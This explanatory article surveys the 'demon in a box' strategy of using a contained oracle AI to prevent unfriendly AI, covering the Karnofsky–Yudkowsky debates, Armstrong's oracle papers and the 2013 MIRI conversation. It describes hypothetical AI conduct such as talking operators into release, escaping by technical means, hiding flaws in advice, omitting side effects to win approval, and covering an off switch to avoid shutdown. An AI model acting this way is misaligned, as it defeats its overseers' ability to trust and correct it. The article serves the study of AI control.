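# The "demon in a box" strategy: using a contained AI to stop unfriendly AI, and the case that it would fail

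## Background: unfriendly AI, oracles and tools

The "demon in a box" strategy is a plan to build a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) that only answers questions or proposes courses of action, and to keep it confined so that it can do nothing else. Its operators would then use its answers to stop anyone from building an AI that escapes human control.

The operators are the people who run the system, question it and act on its answers. Containment, which older texts call "the box", is the set of limits they place on the system's contact with the world. The essay *An AI-in-a-box success model* gives a supporter's reasons for optimism: a safe question-answering machine may be considerably easier to build than an AI that people could trust to act freely, and its builders might finish it soon enough to compete with dangerous AI.

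### Why a capable AI might be unfriendly

The Singularity Institute, a small American charity that studied the risks of advanced AI, used the terms "Friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI". Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the Institute who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised its case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. According to that summary, somebody might build a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way within 20 to 100 years. The machine would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores each possible state of the world, and would act to maximise that score. If the rule is "reasonably harmonious with what humans want", the AI is Friendly; researchers today usually call such a system aligned. An AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare is unfriendly, whether or not anyone intended that. The Institute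 expected AI to be unfriendly by default, because the things people value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue.

An AI with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, not just useless, because very different goals call for the same means. A machine can't prove theorems or cure diseases once it is switched off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown. Extra computing power, money and raw materials also help with nearly any goal. Researchers call these shared means convergent instrumental goals, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential case in 2008 that AI systems would tend to pursue them.

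*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) covers a debate held over a call and six weeks of email, in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute, gave a good example. Suppose somebody asks a question-answering AI, whose only aim is a correct answer, something extremely hard, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check). More hardware would help, and Tallinn worried that the AI might turn the whole planet into "computronium", matter rearranged for computing, to find or test the answer. This would kill everyone, even though the AI had no ill will toward anyone.

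The example depends on the machine pursuing its answer without limit and having some way to reach the hardware. Tallinn acknowledged this, saying that a safe system would have to stop at "good enough" and interact with its surroundings only in restricted ways. He also thought that a program that maximises is easier to write than one that settles for enough, so careless developers would tend to produce the dangerous kind. Karnofsky was not persuaded. He had in mind a program that takes its data and hardware as given, calculates, and prints a result, and he could not see which line of such a program would make it take over a planet.

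### Why one safe AI does not protect the world

Even if a careful group builds an AI that harms nobody, any other group with enough talent and hardware (a "rival project", whether careful or not) can still build a different one. The first group's success does not make a rival's AI safe, and may even show rivals that building such a machine is possible.

The Singularity Institute expected the first Friendly AI to act in the world with such power that nobody could stop it. Such an AI could presumably deal with unfriendly rivals itself, though this would be a drastic solution. A confined AI lacks that power. It can offer protection only through its operators, who must read its advice, understand it, and carry it out at human speed.

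Critics saw early on that this put the careful group at a disadvantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), a sceptical essay about question-answering AI. One reader predicted in a comment that anyone who built such a system would soon face an army of robots made by somebody with fewer scruples. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, observed in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that the burden of human oversight could be small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe, yet still large enough that closely supervised AIs lose out to autonomous ones.

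The strategy therefore needs both a safe machine and what the literature calls a pivotal act, an action large enough that no one can build an unfriendly AI for a long time afterward. The operators have to complete that act within their lead time, the interval between the first contained system and the first comparable uncontained one.

The value of a lead depends on how quickly AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a process called takeoff. Neither a fast nor a slow takeoff clearly favors the plan. If takeoff lasts days, even a tiny lead might be decisive. Karnofsky imagined the owner of a new system having "at least a week head start" and thought a week would be plenty. If takeoff lasts years, the operators can check their work more carefully, but for much of that time their system may be too weak to help with anything pivotal, while rivals follow close behind.

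### Oracles, tools, genies and sovereigns

An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to Bostrom. A tool AI computes and displays options or plans and leaves every action to people. An agent chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal.

Karnofsky gave the line between tool and agent its sharpest form. Let $A$ be the set of possible actions and $D$ the data the program holds. Let $f(a,D)$ be its prediction of what would follow from action $a$, and let $U$ be a score for how well an outcome fits the user's request. Both kinds of program begin by finding the best-scoring action:

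$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(f(a,D))$$

An agent then executes $a^*$, while a tool reports it to the user in readable form, along with the predicted intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best and lets the driver change the settings or ignore the route. He argued that nothing in the program gives it a reason to trick the driver. Tallinn suspected that the real difficulty was hidden in $f$, since a program able to predict the results of any action would already need most of the abilities that make an AI dangerous. Whether a very capable system can stay a tool in Karnofsky's sense is a separate dispute.

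The terms "oracle" and "tool" overlap, and the debaters used them differently. The oracles Karnofsky had read about were either confined unfriendly AIs or AIs carefully built to want to be helpful. He proposed the tool as an alternative to both because it would have no wants at all. Bostrom used "oracle" more broadly, to describe an AI's output rather than its inner workings, so an oracle could be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or an agent that acts only through its answers.

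Bostrom further divided agents into genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own judgement, perhaps towards very distant objectives. Bostrom's categories can include modest systems. He counted the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle, and Grace pointed out that an AI with an ordinary office job would be a sovereign. A member of her reading group proposed industrial robots as present-day genies, and self-driving cars and automated trading systems as sovereigns.

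Take one request, a cure for malaria, and give it to each type.

The oracle's operators ask which compound would clear the malaria parasite from a patient's blood without harming the patient. The oracle gives them a chemical structure and a dose. Chemists still have to make the compound, doctors have to run trials, and someone has to fund the work. If the structure looks suspicious, the operators can discard the answer.

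With a tool, the operators would more likely see a ranked list of options such as a drug, a vaccine, or a change to the genes of wild mosquitoes, each with its predicted cost and side effects. If they disliked the idea of altering a wild species, they could add that as a constraint and run the calculation again.

A genie told to "cure malaria" orders the chemicals, runs the laboratory, ships the drug, and stops. A sovereign with a standing mandate to improve human health could decide on its own to cure malaria first, then move on to tuberculosis without asking anyone.

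The differences matter most when the machine's scoring is wrong. *Tools versus agents*, a short essay on Karnofsky's distinction, describes an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, either to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal, or to kill everybody. The malaria request has the same flaw, because a world without people has no human malaria. If a tool ranks killing everybody first, the operators see the plan and correct the scoring. A genie with the same scoring carries the plan out, unless its builders gave it what Bostrom called a preview, a description of what it is about to do. Both protections depend on a person reading the plan and recognising what is wrong with it, which is much harder when the plan is the structure of an unfamiliar molecule than when it is "kill everybody".

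Bostrom thought the four types could ultimately achieve the same things, since each can more or less imitate the others. An oracle can supply the blueprint for a sovereign, and a sovereign can confine itself to answering questions. The types differ in where people have a chance to intervene. The demon-in-a-box strategy relies on that chance. The operators ask the AI how to keep everyone else from building an unfriendly AI, then carry out the answer themselves. Bostrom was also wary of ranking the types by safety. An oracle that works perfectly still obeys whoever controls it, and he listed misuse among its dangers.

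### Who argued about it

Two organisations did most of the early thinking. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, wanted to work out how to build a Friendly AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom led until it closed in 2024, worked more broadly, studying every sort of threat to humanity's future. The book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* credits the Oxford institute's researchers with helping to bring the idea of superintelligent AI into serious academic study and to the United Nations.

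By 2008 the oracle was already an old suggestion. Yudkowsky complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that people kept reinventing it, usually because they believed that a machine which only answers questions would need no goals. He thought this was a mistake, and that building a trustworthy oracle, though he did not call it impossible, would take much the same work as building a Friendly AI. In the comments he added that Bostrom took the idea seriously, so he reconsidered every year or so how much safety it would provide.

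An early version of the strategy appears, almost as an aside, in the 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn. Karnofsky argued that the Singularity Institute's research might turn out not to matter, for example if a team with a powerful tool AI developed superweapons, took control of the world's resources and stopped the development of other AIs. He did not recommend this. Tallinn considered a weaker case, in which a team uses AI that is superhuman only in certain strategic fields. He put such a team's chance of preventing fully general AI at "nontrivial but significantly below 50%". Both men said they were reporting intuitions. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the original call and was sceptical of the entire discussion. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would most likely not apply to whatever people ended up building.

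Karnofsky's essay of the following year made the disagreement public. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even for an AI that its makers believed Friendly and whose design 100 brilliant people had checked, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He also faulted the Institute for ignoring tools, which he considered much safer. Yudkowsky published a reply that summer. Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box*, a long study of how to use and control an oracle. According to LessWrong's summary, the paper concludes that oracles are probably safer than unconfined AIs. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the whole argument together in 2014.

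Everyone in this debate could still assume that the builders of a powerful AI might want to confine it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, have since called that assumption "quaint". In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that companies now make every effort to connect their AIs to the internet because connected AIs earn more money. They add that a developer that held back would leave the future to a more reckless one.

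### The name

"Demon in a box" is not an established name for the strategy, and the participants wrote about "oracle AI" and "AI boxing". Shira Chess, who teaches media studies at the University of Georgia, uses the phrase in *A Demon in a Box?*. She compares modern AI to a wine cabinet that a man listed on eBay in 2003 with a story that a malicious spirit lived inside it, which he later admitted he had made up. She writes about the habit of describing AI in occult terms, such as Elon Musk's comparison of building AI to summoning a demon, and does not discuss a plan to use a contained AI.

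Karnofsky came closer to the strategy in 2012, when he described the oracle of the Institute's discussions as an unfriendly AI "trapped in a box". He was contrasting it with his own proposal, a tool, which he thought would have no motives and therefore no reason to escape. Calling the contained system a demon assumes, as his opponents did, that it has motives.

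## The plan step by step, and the case for trying it

For the strategy to work, its operators have to succeed at five things in a row.

| Step | What goes in | What should come out | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the system before rivals do | Money, hardware, researchers and a workable design | An oracle or tool that can solve problems people can't, ahead of any comparable uncontained AI | A rival project finishes first, or the system is too weak to help |
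| Keep it contained | The working system and a set of limits on its contact with the world | A system that affects the world only through answers its operators choose to use | It escapes through a technical flaw, or talks somebody into releasing it |
| Get true and useful answers | The operators' questions | Answers that the operators can understand, check and carry out | Answers that are false, harmful, or true but of no practical use |
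| Stop other projects | Those answers, plus the operators' own money, staff and authority | A world in which nobody else can build an unfriendly AI | The operators can't or won't act, or their action misses a project |
| Keep the protection in place | Whatever position the operators have won | Safety for as long as the danger lasts | Someone starts a new project, or the operators lose their grip |

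Some of these failures are much easier to spot than others. Operators will soon notice if their system is too weak to help, and they can try to build a better one, but they may not notice a false answer. Suppose they ask how to find secret data centres from their heat and power use, and the method they get works at every test site but misses one unusual design. They will rely on the method and discover the mistake only when somebody at the overlooked site switches on an unfriendly AI.

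In the last step, the protection has to keep working year after year, and the risk of failure adds up. If it has a 95% chance of surviving any given year, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten years and only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Supporters can answer that it needn't last so long, because better ideas will come along. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* considers a similar argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which an oracle has to serve only until "all contemporary thinking about AI has been thoroughly obsoleted". The essay's author hates the argument and calls it an excuse for going ahead without a plan, but admits there is some truth in it.

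### The arithmetic of a chain

Because every step has to succeed, the chance that the plan works is a product:

$$P(\text{plan works}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all the steps before it have succeeded. If every step has an 80% chance, the plan has about a 33% chance. If one step falls to 10% and the rest stay at 80%, the plan's chance falls to about 4%. Even if the other four steps were certain to succeed, the plan would have only a 10% chance. Supporters therefore have to defend all five steps, since a critic needs to show only that one of them is very weak.

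Nobody has measured any of these chances, and the overall chance depends partly on how many steps the plan is divided into. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an 11% chance overall, so a critic could make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting it up and forgetting to raise the odds of the smaller steps. The same multiplication can be applied to the danger itself. Stuart Armstrong recalled in 2012 that his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had estimated the chance that powerful AI would arrive this century, that it would then improve explosively, and that this would end in disaster. They put such chances between 20% and 80%, and he thought the product was between 10% and 20%.

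People often estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent, which can make the estimate for the whole plan too high or too low. Suppose that containment and truthful answers both depend on what the AI wants. There is a 75% chance that it is willing to help, in which case both steps are sure to succeed, and a 25% chance that it is hostile, in which case each step independently has a 20% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance of success overall, but the chance that both succeed is 76%, rather than the 64% that multiplying would give. This raises the chance for the whole plan from 33% to 39%.

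Suppose the operators keep the AI contained by allowing only very short answers, which makes useful answers less likely. If the chance of useful answers drops to 60%, the chance that the whole plan works drops to about 25%.

*Reverse intent alignment may allow for safer Oracles* describes a plausible way the hostile case could arise, in which developers everywhere build their AIs in much the same way. A contained AI might then expect that, if its operators fail, another AI with goals like its own will win. It would have a reason to escape, give bad advice, and sabotage any attempt to stop other projects. The operators' safeguards could then all fail together, even if each was meant to catch what another missed.

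Whether a 4% or 33% chance of success is good enough depends on what else people could do. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of getting through safely without the plan. If a failed attempt does no harm, a plan with a 4% chance of working raises the overall chance to nearly 14%. If a failed attempt halves the original 10%, perhaps because a careless rival steals the design, the overall chance falls to just under 9%, and it would be better not to try. A plan with a 33% chance of working would be worth trying in both cases.

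*An AI-in-a-box success model* (April 2022) relies on this kind of comparison. It acknowledges that the plan may be hard to carry out and could well fail, but argues that people who are already losing should look for any plan that might still win.

### Why an oracle might be easier to make safe

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did not think oracles were safe. In *Thinking inside the box* they described their review of the available control methods as "generally discouraging", and they found that physical barriers would not be enough. They still concluded that keeping an oracle contained and its answers accurate were "strictly simpler" problems than making AI safe in general. Confinement lets the builders limit what the system knows and where its output goes, and many ways of shaping its motives work better when it has few ways to act.

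Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, repeated both parts of this judgement. He warned that people could fall into an oracle's traps, give in to its manipulation, or come to depend on it. But he called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", since builders can add many further precautions.

Almost any AI that people could safely set free would also be safe to confine. Safe oracles therefore include nearly all Friendly AIs, along with other systems that are safe only in confinement.

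An oracle may also be easier to specify. People disagree deeply about what a free AI should value, but in *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* Armstrong suggested that even Hitler and Gandhi could agree to instruct an oracle to stay in the box and answer accurately. A reader objected that Gandhi would want a long list of exceptions, including questions about making a bioweapon. The reply was that this is a worry about other people's oracles, and that everyone wants roughly the same thing from their own. The reply is fair as a point about design, but it also means that a perfectly built oracle would serve either man.

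Another reader doubted that accuracy was a modest requirement. In the reader's example, a manufacturer asks an oracle how to make paperclips, and it supplies the design of an AI that would turn everything into paperclips. The manufacturer then asks for a method he would be willing to use, and gets the design of a similar AI that looks harmless. The reader concluded that building an oracle that reliably avoids such answers would take nearly as much work as building a Friendly AI. A defender of oracles conceded that people might end up with a limited one that could handle only easier or fully specified questions. Its answers would be safer, but the operators would have much less help in stopping every other project.

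Judging the strategy requires comparing plans, but all these arguments are about how machines compare. Another reader pointed out to Armstrong that even a perfectly safe oracle does little by itself to stop an unfriendly AI from taking over later.

### "An AI-in-a-box success model", premise by premise

*An AI-in-a-box success model* tries to supply the missing plan. It has three premises: that more kinds of AI are safe as oracles than are safe unconfined, that people can build a safe oracle in time, and that the oracle would be useful enough to give its operators a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else could stop them.

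The author starts from three ways an oracle could do harm. It could persuade its operators to release it, escape by technical means such as making its circuits emit radio signals, or stay contained and offer attractive plans with hidden flaws to steer the world towards a state where escape is easier. To guard against the first two, the author proposes keeping outputs short, housing the AI in a shielded room with no network connection, giving it as little information as possible about individual operators, and frequently restarting it from a clean copy so that it forgets who it has been talking to. These measures take time and money, but the author thinks they could work.

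They do much less against bad plans. The author admits that if the AI would rather another AI ruled the world than its operators did, all its answers will be manipulative and "we can expect no good from them". The author also doubts that builders can avoid the problem by making a powerful planner with no goals. The oracle's safety therefore depends on its having the right kind of goals, and the essay suggests two.

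A myopic AI cares only about its reward for the current question, so it has no reason to work on a scheme that wouldn't be rewarded until next year. A reversely aligned AI may care very little about people, but it would much rather have its operators stay in charge than have a different AI take over, and it won't take large risks to gain power.

*Reverse intent alignment may allow for safer Oracles* turns reverse alignment into a number. The AI's own victory scores 1 on the AI's scale of preferences, and the average outcome in which neither it nor its operators win scores 0. The score it gives to a human victory, $R$, is its reverse alignment. Suppose that by helping, the AI gives its operators a chance $h$ of victory, that by trying to escape it gives itself a chance $e$ of victory, and that every other result scores 0. It does better by helping whenever

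$$hR > e$$

If $h$ is 50%, an AI with $R = 0.9$ will help unless its chance of a successful escape is above 45%. With $R = 0.1$, the threshold is 5%. Better containment lowers $e$, so a strong box can make up for fairly poor motives. But if $R$ is negative, the AI would rather see nobody win than see its operators win, and no box can make its advice helpful.

An AI with an unlimited appetite will have an $R$ close to zero. A human civilisation spread across the galaxy might make trillions of paperclips, but these would be worth almost nothing to an AI that could make vastly more by itself. Even an AI with a high $R$ might destroy humanity for a tiny gain once free, so the operators could never relax the containment.

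The case for the second premise, that people can build such an oracle in time, is that these goals are simpler than human values. A training process can directly check a goal like "earn the most reward on this question." Small mistakes should also matter less, since a contained AI has limited power and planning an escape would use computing time it could spend earning the reward. For reverse alignment, the builders need only find something the AI can care about that a human victory would provide almost in full and the likely alternatives would not. The author is sure that many such things exist, but doesn't have "much of an idea" what one would be. In the comments, a reader who liked the idea of a myopic oracle said there was no known way to check or enforce myopia.

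The bigger gap is in the words "in time". The essay explains why an oracle might be easier to build than a Friendly AI, but not why the operators would beat rival groups that skip the safety work altogether.

The author sketches a plan, which he calls "stupid", only as an example of how an oracle could be useful. People draw up the long-term strategy themselves and give the oracle small technical questions whose answers they can test. They first ask for a way to predict share prices over the next few minutes. The author, who has worked in high-frequency trading, points out that one day is enough to test it. If 550 out of 1,000 trades make money, the result is very unlikely to be luck. The AI gets its reward only after the profits arrive, so it gains nothing from a method that only looks clever.

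The operators use $100 billion in profits to set up an intelligence agency with ten times the budget of America's National Security Agency, which the author puts at $10 billion a year. The profits would fund the new agency for one year. The operators ask the oracle for zero-day exploits, which are ways to break into a computer through flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, and test each one on their own machine. They soon know what every AI researcher in the world is doing.

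The operators then have to make those researchers stop. The author suggests bribes but immediately admits that they wouldn't work, and says that this step "may well be the hardest part" without giving details. The author hopes that the operators might hold back other AIs for a decade or more, and worries mainly about government projects.

Asking the AI only for things one can test is a good idea, and it makes false answers less dangerous. But money and surveillance are only preparations for stopping other projects, and the essay gives no reason to put the chance of stopping them at 80% rather than 10%. On the earlier figures, that change would lower the plan's overall chance of success from 33% to 4%.

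### Waiting for Friendly AI

Armstrong studied oracles because, as he wrote in 2012, Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time. He thought an oracle was less likely than a Friendly AI to be safe once built, but more likely to get built at all. He hoped an oracle could help researchers design a Friendly AI, although Wei Dai, who questioned him about this, expected uncontained AIs to follow soon afterwards. A commenter defending oracles under *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* added that people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them, and that a safe predictive oracle would use that strength.

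*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, quantified this kind of trade-off. The Singularity Institute, for which Sotala had done research, wanted to work out a complete theory of Friendly AI and then build the machine before anyone else built a dangerous one. Fox and Sotala thought that teams using messy, imperfect methods would get there first because they didn't have to wait for a theory. They also noted that a proof of safety can contain mistakes and that a working program always departs from its theory, so even the Institute's own AI would need a second line of defence, such as containment.

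They preferred an approach with a 40% chance of delivering 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of delivering complete safety:

$$0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.16 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.10 \times 1.00 = 0.10$$

The figures were only an illustration, and small changes reverse the result. If the imperfect approach delivers 25% safety, the two come out equal. Fox and Sotala wanted people to work on both, without the Institute abandoning its theory.

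Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40% was imaginary. He had met many people with safety ideas that seemed to them to have a 40% chance of working, and he was certain that the real chance was zero. His main reason concerned AIs that rewrite their own programs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a single rewrite corrupts the AI's goals. If each rewrite carries its own independent risk, the chance that the goals survive $n$ rewrites is

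$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

Yudkowsky imagined an AI going through a billion rewrites. With an error rate of one in a million per rewrite, there is effectively no chance that its goals survive. To reach even a 40% chance, the builders would have to get the error rate below one in a billion. Even an AI that is 40% safe would therefore take extraordinary engineering, and builders who aim only for "fairly safe" are unlikely to produce one. Yudkowsky thought they should look for a method of rewriting that doesn't add a separate risk each time, and hoped that the predictable behaviour of computer chips might allow one.

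Other readers disputed the assumption of independence. One argued that a design either has a flaw in the way it rewrites itself or does not, so ten clean rewrites are some evidence that no large flaw exists. The same reader noted that the goals could survive if the risk shrank quickly enough. If the first rewrite carries a 1% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the goals have a 98% chance of surviving for ever. A second reader suggested that a half-finished AI might correct its mistakes as it learned what its makers had intended. A third answered that an AI can learn what its makers wanted without caring about it, just as it can learn the mass of the Moon.

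The discussion then turned to containment as one safeguard among several. Its defenders said an AI is less likely to get past two barriers than one. A sceptic expected a superhuman AI to find a single weakness that defeated them all. Yudkowsky saw some use for tripwires, automatic checks that halt the AI when it does something suspicious, but only because they might show the builders in time that they should give up on a design. He thought it suicidal to fix whatever had set off the alarm and carry on. A team trying to stay ahead of its rivals would lose some of its lead with every design it abandoned.

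Yudkowsky has the stronger argument if an AI rewrites itself repeatedly at great speed. Fox and Sotala had already conceded much of this. They wrote that if an explosive takeoff were certain to follow the first capable AI, the Institute would be right to pursue its theory however poor the odds. But they doubted that it was certain, and Yudkowsky's reply does little to show that it is. His figure of zero for other people's ideas was a judgement, as was their 40%.

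His calculation applies less directly to a contained oracle, because the operators can forbid it to rewrite itself. But the risk still grows with each answer they act on. If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a disastrous mistake that nobody notices, they have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand answers unharmed, so they should ask few questions. A fixed system also never becomes more capable than it was when it was finished, so a rival that lets its AI improve itself can overtake it.

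## Can a capable system answer questions without goals of its own?

The operators of a contained AI can't trust its advice if it would rather see nobody win than see them win, however strong the box is. An AI with no preferences about the world would avoid this problem, since it would have no reason to escape or to hide a trap in an answer. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that people could build such a system and should expect powerful AI to take this form by default.

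### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's model was map software, which computes a route and shows it to the driver without wanting anything. He expected powerful AI to work the same way because practically all existing software already could. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its makers could just as easily have made it list its leading candidates with a score beside each. He thought it was a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything, because none of its instructions tell it to bring about a high-scoring world. LessWrong readers debated the argument under a reprint, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

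Karnofsky doubted two claims he had heard: that powerful AI would come only from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He suggested putting a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, which would end with a better tool. Others feared that a program would seize whatever data it needed to score its options, but Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it prints a proposal for collecting them, and people decide whether to go ahead. They could later stop reviewing the kinds of proposals that had proved harmless. An owner could still turn a tool into an agent on purpose, but then the danger would come from the owner.

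### Search, explanation and persuasion

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an AI needs goals just to decide how to think. It has to choose which facts to look for and which ideas to pursue, and good answers are a tiny fraction of the things it could print. Karnofsky found this vague, since map software also picks good answers from a vast number of bad ones. Yudkowsky gave a more concrete argument in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that summer.

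Karnofsky had sketched a program that checks every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even route planners don't do this. They can use a method such as weighted A* (pronounced "A star"), which repeatedly extends whichever partial route has the lowest value of

$$g + w\,h$$

Here $g$ is the length of the route so far, $h$ is an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high, and $w$ is a weight of at least 1. With $w = 1$ the program finds the shortest route. A higher weight usually makes the search faster, but the result can be up to $w$ times as long as the shortest route. If $w$ is 1.5 and the shortest route is 100 kilometres, the driver may get one as long as 150 kilometres. The route the program returns then depends on the search method as well as the score.

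A route planner that settles for a good enough route wastes some petrol. But if a system is asked how to stop every rival AI project, the plans that score well enough may otherwise have little in common, and the search method will determine which of them the operators see.

Solving hard problems also takes more than checking a long list of possible answers. Anyone can test a proposed solution to a Rubik's cube in seconds, but researchers needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough, and they had to invent new mathematics and write programs to do it. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that does such work better than people must also be capable of original research.

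So a capable tool has to direct its own work towards results. That doesn't mean it has goals outside the calculation. The chess computer Deep Blue searched effectively for winning moves, and nobody worried that it would act outside the game. But Deep Blue's calculations covered only the chessboard, whereas an oracle that advises on how to stop rival projects needs a model of governments, researchers and the operators who will read its answer.

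Those operators also need an explanation. If they asked Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle gives them a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they can't work out by hand how the protein will fold. Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen such answers they would demand plans they could understand, and that this would cause new problems. In an example he borrowed from a reader, Viliam Bur, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and chooses to die at once, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

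Readers discussing *Tools versus agents* drew a distinction that helps here. A program can look for the plan $a$ that would work best if people carried it out, and then describe that plan. Or it can look for the message $m$ that would have the best effects once people read it:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} U(\text{result of doing } a) \qquad\qquad m^* = \arg\max_{m} U(\text{result of showing } m)$$

Suppose $U$ counts only cures. One drug cures 90% of patients but leaves them sterile, and another cures 60% with no side effects. A program that follows the left-hand formula displays the stronger drug and discloses the sterility, so the operators refuse it. A program that follows the right-hand formula predicts this refusal and leaves out the sterility to get a higher score. Both programs use the same $U$ and neither is malicious, but deceiving the operators raises only the second program's score.

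The essay itself raises the related worry that the "AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences". Operators will abandon a plan halfway if it starts to look sinister, and an abandoned plan achieves nothing. An AI that predicts this will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. It will also favour plans that bring the operators back for more advice, since a superintelligent adviser is a valuable resource.

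Karnofsky's case therefore depends on whether builders can make a powerful system that follows the left-hand formula, and can tell that they have succeeded.

### The conversation of October 2013

The following year, Karnofsky brought Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, to question Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), shows that the two sides were closer on some points than their essays suggested.

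Yudkowsky said that an oracle without goals might be possible but would take, by his loose estimate, 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. This surprised Amodei, who had thought Yudkowsky considered the idea unsafe or incoherent. Yudkowsky also said that in 200 years people could build almost anything, including a superintelligence that didn't believe in the number 17. He expected the delay because he thought people would build powerful AI with the help of AI, and he didn't see how a system without goals could help to design itself. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that compilers and proof assistants already helped programmers, though they have no goals.

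Amodei suggested limiting how much an AI remembers between questions. Google Maps, for example, needs little memory because it can work out a new route from wherever the driver is. Yudkowsky replied that if operators ask for an airliner's wing, wipe the AI's memory and then ask for the rest of the plane, the parts must still fit together. A system that can reconstruct its earlier design can also reconstruct any manipulation it built into that design. *An AI-in-a-box success model* proposes restarting the AI frequently from a clean copy, which has the same problem. This removes what the AI has learned about its operators, but every copy starts with the same goals.

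Karnofsky argued that people would easily detect a harmful plan. In reply, Yudkowsky imagined operators who ask for computer code to run a protein laboratory that will cure malaria. The code works, but one part is a small AI that can improve itself. The planner hasn't hidden this part, but its explanation is too hard to follow, and the part has a label like "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The operators give up on the explanation and run the code.

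Amodei proposed that the operators ask the planner to forecast what will happen with the strange component and without it. If the component is an AI that will go on to do other things, the two forecasts must diverge at some point. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless somebody had forbidden the planner to look more than a year ahead to keep it from forming long-term schemes. Steinhardt found this a strange objection, since nobody has to impose that limit. Yudkowsky's point was that everyone has a favourite restriction, and that the restrictions interfere with each other.

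Amodei's test is good, but it has other weaknesses. A design with 10,000 parts needs 10,000 comparisons. If two of the parts each contain a copy of the small AI, removing either one changes nothing, so the operators would have to test about 50 million pairs. They also have to trust the forecasts, which come from the planner they are trying to check.

Steinhardt wanted to ask the AI directly what the world would look like in 20 years. Yudkowsky imagined it answering that tiny machines would have consumed the Earth, and that switching the AI off would make this happen a year sooner. Amodei said he would switch it off anyway. Steinhardt added that people who don't trust an AI enough to believe such an answer shouldn't use it as an oracle.

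Much of this depends on how well people can see what an AI is doing inside, which Amodei called the linchpin of the disagreement. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But he thought researchers first look for methods that work and only then try to understand them. Steinhardt thought finding methods and understanding them went together, because nobody can fix a program without some idea of what it is doing. Yudkowsky also thought that neural networks, which are especially hard to interpret, had lost out to more understandable methods. Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Today's language models are neural networks, which makes Yudkowsky's pessimism about transparency look better founded.

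Late in the conversation, Karnofsky said he might be the more pessimistic of the two about Friendly AI. He put the odds of building one without a tool's help at "basically zero", so he thought people should build the tool first.

Yudkowsky then posed a problem that also applies to tools. He asked for a design for an AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks but lets people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a machine that checks for a shutdown signal every thousand steps and halts if it finds one. Yudkowsky answered that this describes the machine the AI runs on, and that the AI would still have a reason to move to another machine or cover the off button. If there is a 10% chance that somebody presses the button before the AI has placed any blocks, covering it raises the expected stack from 900 blocks to 1,000. Steinhardt accepted that his design would cover the button,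 but thought researchers had to solve simpler problems first.

### How much research an oracle saves

Yudkowsky and other critics argued that a safe oracle would take nearly as much research as a Friendly AI. If so, a team might as well build the Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said in his reply to Karnofsky that he would hire nearly the same people for either project. In 2013 he estimated that 10% of the work on a Friendly AI would go into specifying how it should learn what people value, and 90% into making sure the rest of the system kept to that specification as it improved itself.

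How well the objection holds depends on what the oracle is for.

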